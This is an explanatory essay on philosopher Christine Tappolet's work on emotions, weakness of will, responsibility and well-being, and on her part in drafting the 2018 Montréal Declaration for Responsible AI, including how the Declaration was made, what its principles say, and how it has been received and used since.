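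Ronald de Sousa (2018), in *Les émotions contemplatives et l'objectivité des valeurs* ("Contemplative emotions and the objectivity of values"), used contemplative emotions to argue against Tappolet's realism about values. Fear moves us to protect ourselves, which helps us work out which features of a situation make it fearsome, but admiration for a Giacometti sculpture does not move us to do anything in particular. De Sousa concluded that we cannot identify the objective features behind the sculpture's value, and that this value exists only because we react as we do.

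Tappolet replies that almost every type of emotion is sometimes contemplative, so the argument may imply that all the values we respond to are subjective, including danger. She also rejects the link between objectivity and action. The number of stars in our galaxy makes no difference to what most of us do, but nobody thinks it is subjective. We may agree more about danger than about sculpture simply because we have to. This answers de Sousa's argument, although astronomers can estimate the number of stars without relying on their emotions.

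### Acting against one's better judgment

In her encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*, Tappolet borrows an example from Michael Bratman. Sam is sitting by a bottle of wine late at night, with an important task the next day. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better not to have another glass, but he pours one anyway. If nothing compels him and he has not changed his mind, this is akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment.

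If, as Donald Davidson thought, people who act intentionally are pursuing something they regard as good, it is puzzling that Sam drinks when he thinks it would be better to abstain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that Davidson considered akrasia possible but always irrational. The akratic person has some reason for what he does, but not one he considers good enough, and he finds something "surd", or senseless, in his own behaviour.

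Tappolet (2003), in *Emotions and the intelligibility of akratic action*, argued that emotions can make actions against one's better judgment intelligible. A hiker might judge that she should cross a high footbridge but turn back out of fear. If fear is a perception of danger, the bridge appears dangerous to her whatever she judges, and we can understand why she turns back. Davidson was right that she must see something good or bad in her options, but she can see it through an emotion instead of a judgment. Turning back may even be more rational than crossing, because her judgment may be mistaken.

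Huckleberry Finn is the standard example of a mistaken judgment. He believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he is too fond of him to do it. Some philosophers argue that Huck is still irrational, because he ignores his own conclusion about what he has most reason to do. This is a fair criticism of how Huck reasons, but his friendship with Jim is an excellent reason not to betray him, and Huck's feelings respond to that reason, which his judgment misses.

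Tappolet finds "cool" akrasia, which involves no emotion, much more puzzling, and she is not sure it exists. Even in emotional cases, Tappolet's account explains why the hiker wants to turn back, but not why the hiker's reasons for crossing, which she also appreciates, don't motivate her.

### Akrasia and self-control

Philosophers usually regard akrasia as the clearest example of a failure of self-control. Tappolet (2016), in *Self-control and Akrasia*, showed that this leads to a paradox. The following claims are all plausible, but they cannot all be true:

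1. Nobody who acts akratically is exercising self-control.
2. People sometimes act akratically of their own free will.
3. Nobody acts freely without exercising self-control.

Tappolet accepts that free agency requires self-control, since a person under hypnosis is no freer than a puppet. She also argues that akratic actions, which go against the agent's own better judgment, can be free. There is no contradiction in supposing that Ulysses, not tied to the mast, jumps overboard to join the Sirens while judging that he should not. We also hold people responsible for their akratic actions, which would be unfair if they could not help what they did. Gary Watson disagrees, and asks why Ulysses did not resist if he could have. If Ulysses decided that resisting was not worth the effort, he has changed his mind and is reckless rather than akratic.

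If Tappolet is right that akratic actions can be free, she has to give up the claim that self-control excludes akrasia. The last chapter of the 2016 book, following Karen Jones, suggests how someone could be in control while acting against her better judgment. You act for reasons if you have good habits of thought and action, so that you would not act on an emotion if you had reason to think it was misleading you. Suppose the hiker would have ignored her fear if she had learned that an engineer had just inspected the bridge. Then she is responding to reasons when she turns back, although she is not following her judgment. Sam may well fail this test, since he probably knows not to trust his attraction to the wine.

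Tappolet draws a similar conclusion about autonomy, or governing oneself. In the abstract of her paper *Emotions, Reasons, and Autonomy*, she writes that in at least some akratic actions the agent herself, "not some alien part of her", determines what she does.

Christine Straehle (2018), in *Émotions et les conditions de l'autonomie individuelle* ("Emotions and the conditions of individual autonomy"), worried that Tappolet's test could itself undermine autonomy. Her example is an overprotective father whose fear for his child makes him walk the child to school again. People he trusts have told him he worries too much, so he has reason to doubt his fear. But he may begin to doubt himself in general, and autonomy also requires self-confidence. Tappolet concedes that this could happen, but replies that a mathematician could also go mad after finding a mistake in his proof, and that this is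 no reason to stop checking proofs.

### Responsibility

In the 2016 book, Tappolet rejects a view inspired by P. F. Strawson, on which someone is responsible for an action only if emotions such as resentment or indignation towards that person are appropriate. This view extends the formula for the admirable to moral responsibility. Admiration is obviously connected with the admirable, but neither English nor French has a category of emotions that corresponds to responsibility in this way.

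Her alternative is the "mediation thesis". If a friend lies to you, your resentment is appropriate because she is responsible for the lie, the lie was wrong, and it reflects badly on her. Responsibility therefore helps explain why resentment is appropriate, not the other way round. This seems right about resentment, but Tappolet does not offer it as an account of what responsibility is, so anyone who gives up Strawson's account will need another.

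### Promoting goods and educating emotions

In *Les concepts de l'éthique*, Tappolet and the philosopher Ruwen Ogien defended a form of consequentialism, the view that we ought to bring about the best consequences we can. Classical utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge consequences only by well-being. Tappolet and Ogien were pluralists who thought we should promote several goods, including well-being, autonomy and justice. A pluralist can object to a government that makes all its citizens' decisions for them, even if their well-being does not suffer. Unlike a utilitarian, though, she needs some way to decide how much well-being would make up for a loss of autonomy.

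Tappolet thinks that virtues such as courage and kindness centrally involve dispositions to feel certain emotions, so moral education has to include educating the emotions. This is possible because, as she argued in her work on irrational fears, we can change our emotional dispositions over time. According to the bookseller Standaard Boekhandel, her 2022 introduction to the philosophy of emotion ends by discussing the use of music and narrative art for this purpose. Contemplative emotions may be useful here, because a novel can make its readers feel fear or compassion without requiring them to act.

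### Well-being as fitting happiness

Tappolet later worked with Mauro Rossi on a theory of well-being, one of the goods on the pluralist's list. *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness* (2023) distinguishes happiness, which is psychological, from well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. On their account, happiness is a broadly positive balance of emotions, moods and sensory pleasures. How happy you are depends on how intense these states are and how far they reflect what you value, so the pleasure of eating a cracker adds little to your happiness.

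Rossi and Tappolet think that well-being consists in fitting happiness. In their view, happiness is made up of emotions, moods and pleasures, all of which represent things as having value. When you enjoy your morning coffee, for example, you experience its taste as pleasurable. These states can therefore be fitting or unfitting, and so can happiness itself. To be fully fitting, happiness must also rest on fitting attachments, such as love for someone worth loving.

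Two doctors might each spend ten years on a treatment for the same childhood disease. Both believe that their patients are recovering, and they are equally happy, proud and joyful. The first doctor is right, but the second doctor's assistant has been falsifying the results, and the doctor never finds out. Her joy is about recoveries that have not happened, and her pride is about an achievement she does not have. Her happiness is still partly fitting, because her patients are worth caring about and her coffee is good. But her life is going less well for her than the first doctor's is.

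Her false joy still has some value. Rossi and Tappolet suggest that when we enjoy a positive emotion, we also experience the emotion itself as pleasurable, and this second experience can be correct even if the emotion is wrong about the world. They say the same about Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give us any experiences we liked. A life in the machine could contain some well-being, but less than a life outside it that felt identical.

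A difficult objection concerns ill-being, or how badly a life goes. If only fitting unhappiness makes a life go badly, then unfitting pain should do no harm. But people who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain where it used to be. This pain is unfitting because it represents damage to a leg that no longer exists, yet it is clearly bad for them. Rossi and Tappolet have since edited a book on ill-being, *Ill-Being: Philosophical Perspectives*, which PhilPeople's *Université de Montréal Department of Philosophy* lists as a 2025 Oxford University Press publication.

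Adapting a reply from Paul Boswell, Rossi and Tappolet argue that when pain makes us suffer, part of the experience is directed at the pain itself and represents it as unpleasant. A patient who feels pain in a missing leg is wrong about her leg, but this part of her experience is fitting, and it makes her life worse. The reply works for severe pain but does not cover a mild ache in the missing leg that involves no suffering. On this theory, such an ache is not bad in itself. Rossi and Tappolet find that plausible, but most people with such an ache would still be glad to be rid of it.

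## How did Tappolet come into AI ethics?

Tappolet's known link to AI ethics is the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). According to its credits, a scientific team wrote it, drawing on a public consultation and on discussions with experts and industry. The credits list eighteen people, including Tappolet as a professor and director of the CRÉ. The others include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan; and three more people affiliated with the CRÉ: Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart and Martin Gibert.

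Tappolet was involved in the Montréal Declaration from the start. *Démarche et méthodologie* ("Approach and methodology"; Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) lists her among the ten members of the scientific committee for the conference that launched the project, and among the nine members of the committee that drafted the preliminary version of the Declaration. Only Bengio, Dilhac and Tappolet were on both committees.

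What she did after that is less clear. Dilhac and Abrassart also list the workshop participants, workshop staff, consulted experts and research team, and Tappolet is not on any of these lists. She may still have attended a workshop, since the participant list includes only people who agreed to be named. She is not a listed author of the project's final report (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018).

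Web searches in French and English turn up no talk, interview, article or open letter by Tappolet on AI, though such searches can miss things. We can't infer from her place in the credits what she thinks about the risks of AI, or about whether a machine could have emotions.

### Who started the project

Dilhac appears in the final report's credits as the project's instigator and the head of the committee that developed the Declaration. He taught political philosophy at the Université de Montréal and ran the CRÉ's branch on ethics and politics. He and Abrassart, a professor of design, directed the public consultation.

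Gibert was a researcher at the CRÉ and the ethics adviser to IVADO, a data science institute in Montréal. He was on the nine-member drafting committee and helped write the fictional scenarios for the workshops. The Declaration does not commit Tappolet or anyone else on the team to the argument of his later paper, "The case for virtuous robots" (2023).

According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec wanted to hold an international conference on the social effects of AI, and the university's organising committee proposed using it to launch a declaration. Three of the nine people who drafted the preliminary version were from the CRÉ, including Tappolet, its director. Her position may explain her involvement as well as her research does, since someone organising a declaration on ethics at the university would naturally turn to the head of its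 ethics centre.

### From seven values to ten principles

The organisers presented the preliminary version at the end of the conference, which took place in Montréal on 2 and 3 November 2017. This version set out principles for seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Dilhac and Abrassart explain that a principle tells us how to treat a value. For example, we should increase the well-being of sentient beings and respect people's autonomy. The committee kept the first version simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and add to it.

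More than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups then took part in about fifteen workshops in Quebec and Europe. Some workshops lasted a whole day, and others were three-hour meetings in public libraries, where groups of six to ten people discussed a story set in Quebec in 2025. In one story, a school gives its pupils wristbands that detect stress, and an AI called AlterEgo tells the teacher which children are losing concentration. In another, an eighty-year-old woman lives with a companion robot that reports on her health to her family.

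The participants identified the ethical problems in each story and suggested what Quebec should do about them by 2020. They finished by writing the front page of a newspaper from that year. One group announced a new government committee and a ten-billion-dollar fund for digital literacy.

Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), the project's June interim report, shows how the discussions changed the list. Participants most often gave priority to responsibility, followed by autonomy and privacy. They raised two concerns about justice, one about discrimination and the other about who would share in the benefits of AI, which became separate principles of inclusion and equity. The final version also added solidarity, prudence and environmental sustainability, and dropped knowledge as a separate principle. Digital literacy came under autonomy, and the demand for intelligible decisions came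 under democratic participation.

Dilhac and Abrassart defended their method with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group judges independently and has a better than even chance of answering a question correctly, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each person has a 60 per cent chance, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

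Dilhac and Abrassart admit that people who talk to each other do not judge independently, but they reply that a well-run discussion makes each person more competent and that many workshops make up for the small size of each one. That may be true, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The argument also assumes that ethical questions have correct answers. Tappolet, as a value realist, would accept this, but many philosophers would not.

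The workshops did not vote on the final text. Dilhac and Abrassart say that choosing the principles meant balancing different values and making them consistent, and that the text was not simply a record of what people said at the workshops. The Université de Montréal unveiled the Declaration on 4 December 2018, as it announced in *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018).

### Feelings and values in the Declaration

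The first principle is that AI must "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings", which includes animals. The Declaration does not define well-being. Its clauses mention people's preferences, mental and physical capacities, stress and anxiety, so supporters of several theories of well-being could sign it. It does not include Tappolet's later view that well-being is fitting happiness.

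Another clause allows AI to cause ill-being only if this lets "us" reach a higher level of well-being than we could otherwise. A painful treatment that cures the patient would clearly pass. It is less clear whether a system could make a few people miserable to benefit everyone else, because the clause does not specify whose well-being has to increase.

The third principle protects the "intimacy of thoughts and emotions" from uses of AI that could cause harm, especially those that impose moral judgments on people or on the way they live. It doesn't ban detecting emotions, so a teacher might be allowed to use AlterEgo's wristbands to notice that a child was struggling, but a school could not use them to grade children's characters. Most real cases would probably fall between these, and people would have to argue about what counts as harm.

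Under the fourth principle, solidarity, AI must not threaten "fulfilling moral and emotional human relationships", and it should not replace people in jobs that depend on such relationships. Developers should also avoid encouraging cruelty towards robots that look or behave like humans or animals. The team gave no reason for this last clause, but they put it under solidarity between people instead of the well-being of sentient beings, which suggests they were worried about how cruelty affects us, not whether the robot suffers.

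The preamble warns against the illusion that we can master the future through calculation, and adds that "numbers cannot determine what has moral value". Dilhac and Abrassart similarly argue that although intelligence, even in humans, is largely about following procedures, choosing what to aim for is not. A general can calculate how many people a nuclear weapon would kill, but the calculation has no moral meaning until someone has decided what is good.

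None of this implies that values are objective. The preamble leaves it to citizens to "determine the moral and political ends" that justify taking risks. A constructivist could accept this as meaning that citizens create those ends, while a realist such as Tappolet could take it to mean only that citizens should have the final say, even though they may get it wrong.

The Declaration is a collective text that does not show who wrote or favoured which clause, so the clauses about emotions can't be attributed to Tappolet just because she was the team's specialist on emotions. The team also included other moral philosophers. The clause about relationships has a more direct source in the workshops, where, according to Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, participants in every sector asked for good human and emotional relationships between professionals and the people they serve.

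In the final report, Dilhac and Abrassart also set aside whether robots could develop emotions or feel empathy, the question about AI that Tappolet would be best placed to discuss. They leave it to philosophers of mind, psychologists and neuroscientists. In their view, the practical questions about how to use AI do not depend on the answer.

### Objections from the public

Dilhac and Abrassart record the doubts of people who heard about the project. Some asked whether it was a rather pointless exercise for academics, and what a declaration could change. Others thought there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Another group suspected that regulating AI with ethical principles meant endorsing it, along with the idea that social problems are technical problems, and asked why the team did not criticise AI instead.

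The consultation is the main answer to the charge of academic vanity. Dilhac and Abrassart say that other countries, particularly France, had held similar exercises, but that theirs stood out for its scale and its use of imagined futures. They accept that people often forget reports as soon as they come out, and call for a public debate in the places where politicians and regulators make decisions. Whether this answers the charge depends on what happened afterwards.

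They partly agree with the critics about the number of manifestos. They repeat a warning about "ethics shopping" from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. If each country has its own principles, a company can move its most dubious work to wherever the standards are lowest. Another risk is that talk about ethics becomes so common that nobody takes it seriously. The team responded by talking to the European group and Britain's Royal Society, and noted that their guidelines were converging. This convergence makes the Declaration less likely to add to the confusion, but it also reduces the need for it.

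Their reply to the charge of endorsing AI is that criticism alone will neither stop innovation nor change its direction, so critics should help to steer it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who objects to AI in general, but it works less well against objections to a particular system, because people do sometimes stop particular systems. Dilhac and Abrassart seem to recognise this elsewhere, when they discuss Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses, and ask whether it would be better to train more doctors. The workshop stories, however, mostly started from a Quebec where the systems were already in use, which made it easier to suggest safeguards than to reject the systems.

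Some participants also doubted that governments could or would regulate such a profitable technology. Dilhac and Abrassart concede that the participants have good historical reasons to worry, and a non-binding declaration does not remove those reasons.

### Use since 2018

About 500 people attended the signing in Montréal, according to Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*. By November 2021, 2,369 individuals and 198 organisations had signed (Abitbol, 2021). The project's own list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, later reached 306 organisations, including Quebec's privacy regulator, the National Research Council of Canada and a large Montréal hospital. The Munich embassy of the Republic of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that declared independence as a joke, is also on the list, so the requirements for signing were evidently low.

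Dilhac presented the Declaration to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, where he argued that AI changes people's choices by setting their default options (transcript on openparliament.ca). The project has also funded a small amount of research and training. In December 2023, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI announced $13,276 for a project on access to AI for people with disabilities. About forty people from twenty countries attended a summer school on AI and human rights that year.

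The best evidence about what signatories do comes from *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* ("Report on putting the idea of responsibility into practice") (Bretel, 2023). Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics, contacted nearly 150 of the signatory organisations and interviewed about ten. Many signatories had little to do with computing and had treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics. Some had signed after experiences such as harassment, bereavement or identity theft. Interviewees often used "responsibility" to mean ethics, and Bretel judged that organisations were still working out which ethical and legal problems applied to them.

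One signatory told Bretel in an interview that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's ninth principle, which says it is not reasonable to blame a system's developers or users when it is reliable and used as intended but still does harm. A company could agree to pay for the damage without accepting blame, but the principle does not seem to have guided this signatory's thinking.

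Bretel concluded that the Declaration's concepts did not need updating, even for generative AI. But he had few interviews, and the organisations that replied were probably the most interested. Dilhac was also one of his supervisors, so the study was not independent of the project.

There is little evidence from more recent years. The Declaration still comes up in introductions to the field, such as a lecture by Catherine Tessier, who is responsible for research ethics at ONERA, the French aerospace research agency. *Éthique et intelligence artificielle* (Tessier, 2026) mentions it with texts from the OECD and UNESCO as an example of recommendations on AI ethics, then turns to the European Union's AI regulation, which bans some systems and sets binding requirements for those it classes as high-risk.
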